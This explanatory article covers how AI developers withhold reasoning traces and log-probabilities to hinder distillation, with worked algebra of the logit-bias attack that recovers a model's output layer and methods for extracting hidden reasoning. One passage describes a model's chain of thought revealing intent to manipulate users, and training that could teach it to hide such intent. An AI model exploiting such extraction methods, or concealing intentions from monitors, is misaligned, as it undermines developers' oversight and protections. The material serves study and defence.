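# Hiding Chain-of-Thought and Log-Probabilities to Make Model Outputs Less Useful for Training

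## What a model's outputs contain and how they train another model

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question one small piece of text at a time, computing a new set of probabilities for each piece. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access through an API, the interface through which customers' programs send requests and receive outputs. Customers never get the model itself, but they do get its outputs, which make good training data. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation.

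Developers routinely distil their own models to get smaller and cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an association of AI developers, distinguishes this authorised use from adversarial distillation, in which an outsider trains on the outputs, often in breach of the developer's terms. Developers withhold parts of what their models produce to make the outsider's work harder. A natural measure of how well this works is the query ratio, which is the number of queries (requests to the teacher, with their responses) needed to bring a student to a given score under a restriction, divided by the number needed without it. A ratio of 1 means the distiller needs no extra queries, and a ratio of 100 means a job of 10,000 queries becomes a job of a million.

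### From a request to a token

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose a customer asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Software cuts the question into tokens, and many layers of computation turn them into one list of numbers, the internal vector, whose length is the hidden dimension. A final matrix, the output layer, multiplies that vector and yields one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the whole process as

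$$f(p) = \mathrm{softmax}(W \cdot g(p))$$

where p is the prompt, g(p) the internal vector and W the output layer. In LLaMA, a family of models whose weights Meta released, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the hidden dimension runs from 4,096 to 8,192. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000. So the output layer turns a short vector into a much longer one, a mismatch that lets an outsider with enough logits work out facts about W itself.

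The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, and divides by the total, which makes them add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For example, a model with a vocabulary of only four tokens might give "21", "7", "3" and "147" the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 65.7, so the probability of "21" is 54.6 / 65.7, or 83.1%. The model's software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next token.

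A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability. A token's log-probability equals its logit minus a constant that is the same for all tokens, here 4.185, the logarithm of 65.7. The differences between log-probabilities are therefore exactly the differences between logits, and only the constant is lost.

Some APIs also let the customer add a number, called a logit bias, to chosen logits before the softmax. Customers usually use it to ban or force a word. The right half of the table shows the effect of adding 6 to the logit of "147".

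| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Logit with bias | Probability with bias | Log-probability with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 4 | 83.1% | −0.185 | 4 | 11.7% | −2.149 |
| 7 | 2 | 11.2% | −2.185 | 2 | 1.6% | −4.149 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.1% | −3.185 | 1 | 0.6% | −5.149 |
| 147 | 0 | 1.5% | −4.185 | 6 | 86.2% | −0.149 |

APIs that return log-probabilities usually cover only the few most likely tokens, but a customer can use a bias to bring another token into view. Suppose the API shows the top two tokens, and "147" is not one of them. If the customer adds a bias of 6 to the logit of "147", it comes first, two units above "21". Subtracting the 6 shows that the original logit of "147" was 4 below that of "21". According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, a customer may set biases from −100 to 100 and ask for up to 20 tokens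 at each position, though support for these settings varies by model. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned the complete list of logits.

### What a reasoning model adds

A reasoning model generates working before its answer. The working is ordinary text, generated token by token from the same softmax as the answer. The blog post *what is reasoning* illustrates this with GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with public weights. One special marker opens the working, another opens the final answer, and a parser sends the working and the answer to separate streams. The full working is called the reasoning trace. According to OpenAI's customer guide *Reasoning models*, a trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

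Customers of closed models mostly do not see the full reasoning trace. They can ask for a summary of it, but they still pay for the full trace. Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's *Gemini thinking* describe much the same arrangement as OpenAI's guide. At Anthropic, a separate model writes the summary. All three companies can also send the customer's program an encrypted reasoning block that the customer cannot read. The program sends the block back on the next turn so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

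### Two forms of distillation

One form of distillation trains a student model to match the teacher's probabilities. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) named the method and argued that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers contain information. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot, a difference that the plain label "car" leaves out.

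Hinton and colleagues measured how much a large network's probabilities help a small one learn to recognise handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a small one trained only on plain labels made 146. When the small network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. For this matching, they first divided the logits by a "temperature" of 20, which flattens the probabilities so that the small ones count for more. In another trial, they removed every 3 from the small network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they adjusted a single number in the network, which they tuned on the test set itself. They concluded that a network trained on such probabilities can often learn from much less data, which would mean fewer queries for a distiller.

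The other form imitates text. The teacher writes responses and the student trains to reproduce them, a procedure called supervised fine-tuning. The difference between the two forms is easiest to see in the quantity that training makes small. If q is the teacher's probability for each token and p the student's, the two losses at one position are

$$L_{\text{match}} = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k \qquad\qquad L_{\text{text}} = -\log p_{\text{sampled}}$$

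A training step moves each of the student's logits in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own. If the student starts at 25% on each of the four tokens, training on the teacher's probabilities moves the logits in proportion to +0.58, −0.14, −0.21 and −0.23. Training on the sampled text "21" changes these values to +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, so the step penalizes "7" and "147" equally. About one time in six, the teacher samples something other than "21", and the step pushes the student towards an error.

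Over many samples of the same prompt, though, the average text step converges on the matching step, so a distiller can estimate the hidden probabilities by sampling repeatedly. In the toy example, "147" appears on average once in 66 samples. Estimating its probability to within about 10% would take about 6,500 samples, compared with one query to an API that returns the probability. That figure greatly overstates the extra sampling a real distiller needs, because the distiller doesn't have to know the probability of "147" so precisely. A student trains on many different prompts, and much of the noise averages out across them.

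Early evidence from machine translation suggests that training on text works rather well compared with training on probabilities. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) compared students trained on the teacher's finished translations with students trained to match its probabilities word by word. The students trained on translations did better from English to German and about as well from Thai to English. This is a little surprising, since a single output translation accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability in one language pair and 2.3% in the other. However, Kim and Rush chose each translation by beam search, which uses the teacher's probabilities to look for the most likely sentence, whereas an API customer gets whatever the provider's sampler draws.

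Imitation needs only text from an API, while matching needs log-probabilities, ideally for every token. Standard versions of matching also need a student with the teacher's vocabulary, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out for web-browsing agents. In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. One version in *DIAL-OPD* (2026) uses a single number per token, the teacher's log-probability for the token the student chose. However, OpenAI's chat reference describes log-probabilities for tokens that its own model generated, which is different from scoring a customer's text. Researchers often call access to log-probabilities white-box and access to text alone black-box. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) treats conventional white-box methods as infeasible against closed models because their logits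 are unavailable.

### One question, five outputs

An API might return any of the following for the question about 1071 and 462. The question is Anthropic's own example, and the summary row is based on Anthropic's summary. The trace is an illustration, and the numbers in the last two rows come from the toy vocabulary above.

| Output | For this question | What it would teach a student |
|---|---|---|
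| Answer | 21, perhaps with a short explanation | The result, and as much of the method as the explanation contains |
| Reasoning summary | Euclid's algorithm: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147; 462 = 3 × 147 + 21; 147 = 7 × 21 | The method and the main intermediate results |
| Full reasoning trace | The same divisions, with the choice of method, any false start, and a check such as 1071 = 21 × 51 and 462 = 21 × 22 | How to search for a method, check a result and recover from a mistake |
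| Top log-probabilities | "21" at −0.185, "7" at −2.185 | How strongly the teacher favoured each token, and over which close rivals |
| Full logits | 4, 2, 1, 0, and so on through the whole vocabulary | The teacher's score for every alternative at every step |

The summary leaves out almost nothing on a question this easy. It must leave out a great deal when the trace is 20,000 tokens long, and problems that need such long traces are the ones for which a distiller most wants a strong teacher. The Frontier Model Forum calls traces a prime target because they record how the model got to its answer. Withholding the trace also withholds any log-probabilities for its tokens. A distiller without the trace can still have another model write a substitute, called a rebuilt trace, from the answer and the summary. Whether students learn as much from rebuilt traces as from the originals has to be tested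 by experiment.

### Why reinforcement learning often follows

After training a student to imitate the teacher, a distiller can continue with reinforcement learning. The student makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A program can easily check the answer 21, so the student needs no further help from the teacher. But this method can only reinforce what the student already does occasionally. Suppose a student solves a hard problem once in 10,000 tries. A batch of 64 attempts will contain a success about 0.6% of the time. If distillation raises the student's success rate to one in 100, 47% of batches will contain a success that training can reinforce.

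In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) used mathematics problems to measure pass@1, the chance of a correct answer at the first attempt, and pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 more than distillation did in nearly every model they tried, while distillation raised pass@k more when k was large. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the highest pass@1. They tested this combination only on student models of up to 3 billion parameters, which are tiny compared with commercial models, but developers who publish their methods often train in the same order.

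A student trained on poorer outputs may score badly right after distillation and then catch up during reinforcement learning, because it needed only enough from the teacher to begin solving problems occasionally. A query ratio used to measure a restriction can therefore be too high if it is calculated before reinforcement learning.

### Copying abilities and recovering parameters

The discussion so far concerns a student that behaves like the teacher. An outsider might instead want the teacher's parameters, the numbers inside it. Both aims are called "model extraction" or "model stealing", and the terminology is not settled. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies parameter recovery as a type of functionality extraction, while *JudgeStealer* (2026) treats the two as separate categories. Separating them is more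 useful here because different outputs serve the two aims.

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, ranked the possible goals of copying a model by difficulty. The easiest is task accuracy, which requires the copy to do the job as well as the original but not to make the same mistakes. Fidelity is harder because the copy must agree with the original on a given range of inputs, errors included. Functional equivalence requires agreement on every possible input. For many networks, the exact weights cannot be recovered from inputs and outputs alone. In the networks they studied, for example, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out doesn't change the network's behaviour, so no query could reveal which version the owner has.

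A commercial distiller wants a student that performs tasks accurately. It hardly matters whether the student's matrices resemble the teacher's, and the student may well have a different architecture and size. Parameter recovery uses algebra to calculate a model's weights from precise numerical outputs, and so far it has recovered only a small part of a large model. Carlini and colleagues recovered the output layer of some OpenAI models, up to an unavoidable ambiguity of the kind just described. The corresponding layer in the smallest LLaMA model has 4,096 × 32,000 parameters, about 131 million, or roughly 2% of the model's 7 billion. Zhao and colleagues consider complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters.

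The output layer alone would not let anyone solve a maths problem, because the earlier layers do that work. An API that returns full logits but no reasoning trace would expose the model's output layer while withholding the most instructive text. An API that returns full traces as plain text, without log-probabilities or logit bias, provides almost nothing for calculating the output layer, but its text is close to ideal for training another model to imitate it.

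## What developers have shown and withheld, and the reasons they gave

Developers restricted log-probabilities before reasoning traces. In March 2024 OpenAI changed how its API handled log-probabilities, after researchers had used the earlier setup to calculate part of its models' parameters. Six months later it released its first reasoning models and hid their traces from the start. Google and Anthropic showed their models' full reasoning until May 2025, when they switched to summaries. DeepSeek and other companies that publish their models' weights still show everything.

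### Reasoning traces since o1

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. The API returned the answer without the reasoning trace, but OpenAI charged customers for the trace's tokens as if they were part of the answer. Willison (2024) complained about this the same day in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI advised customers to allow about 25,000 reasoning tokens for prompts that suited the new models, so a customer could easily pay for far more hidden text than visible text. The ChatGPT app showed a summary of the trace. OpenAI warned some users who pressed o1 for the full trace that they might lose access.

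In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with public weights and a fully visible reasoning trace. Anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can read all of its reasoning and every logit. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, released later that year, also has a fully visible trace, as users worked out in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI still hides the reasoning of the models it sells.

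API customers waited seven months for summaries of OpenAI's hidden reasoning. On 16 April 2025, Willison used his GitHub account to post an API request for a summary of the reasoning of o3, a successor to o1 (simonw, 2025). OpenAI's servers had accepted the request.

Google, by contrast, began to disclose less. Gemini 2.5 Pro displayed its raw reasoning in AI Studio, a website where developers try out prompts, and VentureBeat counted this among the model's main advantages over o1 and o3. At its I/O conference in May 2025, Google replaced the raw reasoning in AI Studio with summaries. It also began offering summaries through the API, which had provided no reasoning since Google removed it some months before. AI Studio users protested at length in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, where one wrote that DeepSeek's R1 had become more valuable to them than Gemini.

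Anthropic began summarising longer reasoning traces in May 2025, with the Claude 4 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had shown its full reasoning.

OpenAI has since added a contractual restriction to the technical one. Its revised usage policy, in effect since 20 November 2026, explicitly forbids attempts to extract hidden reasoning, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The policy also bars customers from using OpenAI's models to write, grade, rank or filter training data for a competing model. These bans apply even to people who do the work for someone else and never train a model themselves. Businesses now need OpenAI's approval before reselling direct access to its models.

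### Log-probabilities and logit bias

Until March 2024, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for up to five tokens at each position, and setting a logit bias changed those log-probabilities. A customer could therefore use a bias to bring any token into the list, as with "147" in the earlier example. Carlini and colleagues used this to recover the output layer of several OpenAI models, and found that Google's PaLM-2 was vulnerable to the same attack. They told both companies before publishing, and both then added defences that blocked the attack or made it more expensive.

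OpenAI's customers noticed the change before they knew the reason. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that a bias had stopped affecting the reported log-probabilities on 3 March, although it still steered what the model wrote. A user in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* dated the change to 4 March and found that the list of top log-probabilities had grown from five tokens to 20. Carlini and colleagues published their paper about a week later, and on 14 March *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) reported a similar attack.

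In the toy vocabulary, a bias of 6 on "147" still makes the model answer "147" about 86% of the time. But the API now reports log-probabilities from before the bias, so "147" stays at −4.185 instead of rising to −0.149. In a real vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, customers can no longer bring a token from below the top 20 into the list, however large the bias. A user in *Logit_bias not working as expected* said OpenAI made the change because researchers could otherwise work out model parameters. This is probably right, given what Carlini and colleagues report about the defences.

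The longer list suggests that OpenAI was worried about someone extracting its parameters and not much about distillation. Twenty alternatives per position give a student model more to match than five do, and a company trying to keep its probabilities out of training sets would be unlikely to make that increase. Distillers who trained on text alone were unaffected and needed as many queries in April 2024 as in February.

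Reasoning models came with a broader restriction. In a 2025 guide to using OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service, Microsoft listed log-probabilities and logit bias among the settings that reasoning models did not accept. The list also included temperature and several other controls over how the software picks each token. Most of these other controls have little to do with distillation, which suggests that OpenAI restricted the settings at least partly to simplify the product or for technical reasons.

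The rules then varied from model to model. A user in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* tested gpt-5-chat-latest, the version of GPT-5 tuned for conversation, and found that it accepted a logit bias but refused requests for log-probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user quoted an error message that ruled out log-probabilities for reasoning models, but got some from GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return log-probabilities only when the customer sets the reasoning effort to "none", which probably explains the discrepancy. A distiller therefore cannot get the benefit of the model's reasoning and its log-probabilities in the same response.

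Anthropic had less to change. In 2024 its API offered neither log-probabilities nor logit bias, so the attacks gave it nothing to withdraw.

### The position by provider

The entries on reasoning describe the position in 2026. Those on log-probabilities come from different dates, which the table gives where they are older.

| Provider | Reasoning | Log-probabilities and logit bias |
|---|---|---|
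| OpenAI | Summary on request, plus an encrypted reasoning block | Up to 20 tokens per position on models that support it; a bias no longer changes the reported values. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only with reasoning switched off |
| Google | Summary, plus an encrypted block that Google calls a thought signature | Defences added to the PaLM-2 API in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Summary written by a separate model, plus an encrypted reasoning block | Neither offered in 2024 |
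| Open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss | Full trace | Every logit, for anyone who runs the model |

### The reasons given for hiding reasoning

OpenAI named three considerations in its decision to hide o1's chain of thought: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning. Most of its statement, which Willison quotes, is about monitoring. OpenAI argued that the chain of thought might reveal a model's intentions, for instance that it is trying to manipulate the user, but only if the model writes freely. If OpenAI trained the chain of thought to be polite and to comply with its policies, the model might learn to leave out signs of bad intentions. But an untrained chain of thought may contain material that OpenAI does not want customers to read, so OpenAI hides it.

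OpenAI did follow through on monitoring, which it lists among its layers of defence in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The worry about unsuitable content also has some support. In *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, Schneier (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper whose authors recovered hidden traces and found hazardous information in some of them, even where the model had refused a harmful request in its visible answer.

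OpenAI's monitoring argument only weakly supports hiding traces, because OpenAI can read a trace equally well whether or not the customer sees it. Hiding helps only indirectly, by preventing complaints about ugly or alarming traces that might tempt OpenAI to train them to look more presentable. That temptation is real, but OpenAI could have reduced it by showing traces only to developers who asked for them and accepted what they might find. It released gpt-oss with its full reasoning visible, so it does not always consider raw traces unfit to publish.

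Google's stated reason for showing summaries instead of raw reasoning was user experience. TechIssuesToday identifies the author of Google's reply in *Massive Regression* as Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead for AI Studio and the Gemini API. Kilpatrick wrote that very few people read the raw reasoning in the Gemini app and that summaries made a better product there. This argument has some merit. According to *what is reasoning*, the traces of open-weight models can be long and confusing, which is a good reason to keep them apart from the answer. But Kilpatrick conceded that developers had a case. He called restoring raw reasoning in AI Studio "something we can explore" and could imagine it becoming a critical requirement as models did more of their work inside the trace.

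User experience explains why a consumer app would show summaries by default, but not why Google removed raw reasoning from the API, where developers decide what their users see. Kilpatrick did not mention distillation, but a forum user in the same thread suggested that Google did not want competitors to train on Gemini's reasoning. The order of events fits this explanation fairly well, because Google removed raw reasoning from the API first, and an API is the easiest place to collect traces in bulk.

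OpenAI had been more open about its commercial interest. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training models on reasoning it had paid to develop. That reasoning is so valuable, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026), because reinforcement learning does more for a model that starts stronger, and the developer can use the gains to train the next model. A distiller can skip many rounds of this training by using the finished model's outputs.

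The summaries may have undermined this protection within three months. On 5 December 2024 the technology blogger Gruber (2024) quoted a report in The Information, a technology news site. It cited a person who had spoken to OpenAI's researchers and said the researchers believed some rivals were already training reasoning models on data from o1. The rivals could collect o1's summaries and train on traces rebuilt from them. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one anonymous person relaying other people's beliefs, with no figures on how many queries the rivals made or how good their models became. The API did not yet return summaries, so the rivals would presumably have had to gather them from ChatGPT, which is harder to do at scale. Gruber had little sympathy for OpenAI, which had trained its own models on web pages without asking permission.

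### From trade secrets to dangerous skills

By 2026 developers were giving more weight to safety as a reason for withholding this information. In its brief of 23 February, the Frontier Model Forum argued that even if a developer has trained its model to refuse help with cyberattacks, a student model trained on that model's programming work can acquire the skill but little of the tendency to refuse. The brief lists mathematics and science, programming and the use of software tools, image interpretation, and general reasoning as common targets of distillation. Scientific reasoning could also help someone trying to make biological or chemical weapons.

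According to the brief, companies typically obscure the full reasoning of their models, and distillers use several methods to extract it. The most direct is to ask a model to write out its reasoning on a hard problem. A distiller can also ask the model to criticise and improve a draft chain of reasoning, or to grade other answers and explain the grades in detail. Hiding the trace does little against requests for criticism and grading, because the useful reasoning appears in the ordinary answer. Developers can't simply refuse these requests, because a student who wants comments on a proof sends much the same prompt as a distiller. The Forum also points out that the quality of the copy depends partly on how many outputs the distiller can obtain, which makes the number of extra queries important, but it doesn't estimate that number.

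OpenAI and Anthropic made similar arguments. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, said that a reasoning trace can contain information absent from the final answer and can help others reproduce a model's capabilities. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026, objected that distillers copy advanced capabilities without building safeguards to match.

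OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, added the more specific claim that full reasoning traces spread dangerous cyber skills. The ability to find software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, and the company made a similar point about biology, according to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). To support the cyber claim, OpenAI trained one student model on full traces from programming and defensive security work, and another on summaries of the same kind of work. After some reinforcement learning, and with the largest allowance for reasoning, the first scored 36.0% and the second 26.2% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws. With a small allowance, the student trained on summaries did better, as 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that large numbers of full traces, even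 from permitted work, would teach skills that carry over to other uses.

This is a better argument for hiding reasoning than any OpenAI offered in 2024, because a measurement supports it. It still cannot explain OpenAI's original decision two years earlier. It also only partly explains why OpenAI hides the trace for questions about greatest common divisors as well as questions about software flaws. A company concerned only with cyber skills might withhold less, but it would then have to sort harmless requests from risky ones, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that skills learned on one task carry over to others.

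The commercial motive was therefore probably the main one at the start, and OpenAI never denied having it. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that companies are starting to treat reasoning as proprietary, much like model weights, even though customers have paid for it and need it to supervise automated work. The safety and commercial motives are hard to separate now because one restriction serves both. OpenAI's November statement mixed them further by adding national security. In it, the company asked for laws letting the US government identify and sanction foreign groups that extract American models' capabilities, and for stricter chip export controls. Such measures would reduce the spread of dangerous skills and also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

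### Which reasons extend to log-probabilities

Most of these reasons do not apply to log-probabilities. User experience is not a reason to withhold them, because customers see them only if they ask for them. Monitoring is not a reason either, because OpenAI can inspect its own models' logits whatever it sends to customers. A list of numbers also does not embarrass anyone in the way that an unfiltered train of thought might.

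The competitive reason for withholding information also applies to log-probabilities. They can expose a model's parameters, which prompted the changes of March 2024, and they can help a student model learn, as Hinton and colleagues showed with handwritten digits. Only the risk of exposing parameters seems to have influenced OpenAI's decision at the time.

The safety reason would also apply to log-probabilities if they made dangerous skills easier to copy, but developers have published little evidence that they do. OpenAI's cyber experiment compared only two kinds of text. The Frontier Model Forum lists five methods of adversarial distillation, none of which uses log-probabilities, and its brief mentions access to a teacher's probabilities only in connection with authorised distillation. Outsiders may have ignored log-probabilities because text works well enough, or because they had little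 choice, since OpenAI's reasoning models stopped returning them.

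## The algebra by which token scores reveal the output layer

The attack that led OpenAI to change its API in March 2024 targets the last step of a language model's computation, in which the output layer W turns the internal vector h into the logits z:

$$z = Wh$$

W has one row per token. To compute a token's logit, the software multiplies each entry of that token's row by the matching entry of h and adds up the products. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096 therefore computes 100,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers. The logits cannot all vary independently, and an outsider who sees enough of them can work out how many numbers they came from.

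### Why the logits fill only a small space

Suppose the toy model with four tokens has a hidden dimension of two. The table gives its output layer and the logits for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, h = (2, 1) | Prompt B, h = (1, 2) | Prompt C, h = (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | (1, 2) | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 147 | (1, −2) | 0 | −3 | 3 |

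Prompt A gives the logits used earlier. The row for "21" equals the row for "7" plus twice the row for "3", so the same relation holds among their logits on every prompt. Similarly, the logit of "147" is always the logit of "7" minus twice the logit of "3". Across prompts, the logits for C are twice those for A minus those for B.

The same holds at full size. Every logit vector is a weighted sum of the columns of W, with the entries of h as the weights. W has as many columns as the hidden dimension d, so all logit vectors lie in a space of at most d dimensions, which Finlayson and colleagues call the model's image. Carlini and colleagues express this as a bound on rank, the number of independent columns in a matrix. If an outsider stacks the logit vectors from n prompts side by side in a matrix Q, and H is the matrix of the corresponding internal vectors, then

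$$Q = WH, \qquad \mathrm{rank}(Q) \le d$$

The rank equals d as long as W and H both have rank d. This could fail only if the internal vectors, or the rows of W, lie in a space of fewer than d dimensions.

The outsider can measure the rank of Q without knowing W or H. The singular value decomposition, a standard procedure, breaks any matrix into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how strongly the data extend along it. The three toy prompts give singular values of 8.02, 4.76 and 0. Two are above zero, so the hidden dimension is two.

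Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the surplus singular values are tiny but not exactly zero. Carlini and colleagues therefore sort the values and look for the sharpest drop, measured as the ratio between consecutive values. They need more prompts than the hidden dimension, because with fewer, every singular value is well above zero and the test shows only that the hidden dimension is at least the number of prompts. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop appeared once they had slightly more than 2,048 logit vectors. For GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768, because eleven directions were too weak to detect at normal precision.

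This sharp drop comes from the output layer. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) examined logits across many combinations of earlier text and continuation, and found singular values that decline gradually, roughly as a power law, so they don't give an exact dimension.

Log-probabilities work as well as logits. The two differ by a constant that changes from prompt to prompt, but the outsider can remove it by subtracting each list's average. For prompt A, the logits average 1.75 and the log-probabilities average −2.435, and after the subtraction both lists become 2.25, 0.25, −0.75 and −1.75. Subtracting the average is a linear operation, so the centred vectors still fit into d dimensions.

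### Recovery up to an unknown transformation

The same decomposition also yields the output layer, with one ambiguity. Carlini and colleagues show that multiplying the directions by their singular values gives a matrix equal to WG, where G is some unknown d × d matrix. No further processing of the logits can identify G, because for any invertible G

$$Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h)$$

For example, suppose G has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The toy output layer becomes (1, 3), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, −1), and the internal vector for prompt A becomes (1, 1). The logits are still 4, 2, 1 and 0. A model with this output layer, whose earlier layers produced the altered internal vectors, would answer every query exactly as the original does.

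G contains d² unknown numbers, about 17 million in the smallest LLaMA model, whose output layer has 131 million. The outsider learns how the tokens' logits depend on one another, like the two rules in the toy model, but not the values in W, the lengths of its rows or the angles between them. The earlier layers also stay secret. They contain nonlinear steps, and Carlini and colleagues point out that even one such step breaks the argument, so they doubt a direct extension could recover the whole model.

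An outsider can in principle narrow G down. Most models rescale the internal vector just before the output layer, which places the internal vectors on a sphere. Multiplying by W turns the sphere into an ellipsoid, and an outsider who fits that ellipsoid can recover W up to a rotation or reflection. That would reveal the lengths and angles and remove about half the unknowns. But Carlini and colleagues need roughly d²/2 logit vectors for the fit, or 8.4 million when the hidden dimension d is 4,096, and the computing time can grow with the sixth power of d. They did it on Pythia-14M, a very small model.

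Later papers agree that this is impractical for large models. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) calls it practically infeasible with known methods and proposes using the ellipsoid to verify which model produced an output. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) puts the number of queries on the order of d³, or about 69 billion for d = 4,096.

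The algebra can recover the output layer only up to a rotation, because Carlini and colleagues prove that a model with suitably rotated layers gives identical outputs. They suggest that rounding might resolve this ambiguity. Companies often store weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits, and probably only one choice of G would turn the recovered matrix into properly rounded numbers. Finding that G is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

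### How logit bias exposed the full list

All of this assumes complete logit vectors, and production APIs showed only a few log-probabilities per position. Logit bias made up the difference. If a customer adds biases b to the logits, the API reports for token i

$$y_i = z_i + b_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j + b_j}$$

The last term depends on every logit in the vocabulary, most of which the customer has not seen. But it is the same for all tokens in one response, so it cancels when the customer compares two of them. Let R be the likeliest token, which gets no bias and serves as the reference, and let token i get a bias B large enough to bring it into the visible list. Then

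$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

In the earlier example, this put the logit of "147" 4 below that of "21".

An API that shows five tokens per query can show the reference token and four others. With a vocabulary of 100,000, one full logit vector therefore takes about 100,000 / 4 = 25,000 queries. Recovering the output layer of a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 takes at least 4,096 such vectors, or about 102 million queries. Finding only the hidden dimension takes far fewer queries, a little over 4 million, because slightly more than 4,096 tokens per prompt are enough to reveal the rank.

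Using all five visible places for new tokens should reduce the number of queries to 20,000. This is possible without a reference token because the probabilities of the whole vocabulary must add up to one. Both research teams found the method numerically unstable, though, because the biased tokens take almost all of the probability and the calculation depends on the tiny remainder. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, it needed 0.64 queries per token, compared with 0.25 for the reference method, and gave less precise results. Forcing the model to write the same token repeatedly was more useful. Each response then contained log-probabilities for several positions, which cut the number of queries several times over. It also cut the number of tokens they paid for, by up to half if the API added no tokens of its own to a query. GPT-3.5 Turbo added seven to every query, so the saving could approach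 ninefold for that model.

Once someone knows the model's image, they need fewer queries to recover each new logit vector. In the toy model, the logits of "7" and "3" determine the other two. In a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, about 4,096 suitably chosen logits determine all 100,000, so recovering a new vector takes about 1,000 queries instead of 25,000. Finlayson and colleagues note that one person could work out the image and share it with everyone else.

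Even so, obtaining complete logits always took too many queries for large-scale distillation. Suppose a distiller wants the teacher's full logits at every position in 10,000 responses of 500 tokens each. At 1,000 queries for each of the 5 million positions, that takes about 5 billion queries, compared with 10,000 for the text alone. A distiller who wanted log-probabilities would almost certainly have settled for the few that came with each response.

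### Working from the chosen token alone

A customer can recover logits even from an API that accepts a bias but returns no log-probabilities. The customer sets the temperature to zero, so that the model always returns the token with the highest logit, and then looks for the smallest bias that makes another token win. In the toy model, "147" overtakes "21" once its bias exceeds 4. The customer might try 50, then 25, 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125, where "21" wins again, and then keep halving the interval between 3.125 and 6.25.

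This takes many more queries. Finlayson and colleagues estimate 800,000 per vector for biases of up to 100 and a precision of one millionth. That figure appears to use a base-10 logarithm, whereas repeated halving needs about 27 steps per token, or 2.7 million queries per vector.

Carlini and colleagues reduce the number of queries by biasing up to 300 tokens at once. The token the model returns must have a biased logit at least as high as all the others, so each response yields hundreds of inequalities. Their best version sets the biases so that every token has a roughly equal chance of being returned, because the customer learns most from a response that is hardest to predict. This version recovered logits to 18 bits of precision with 3.7 queries per token, or about 370,000 queries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

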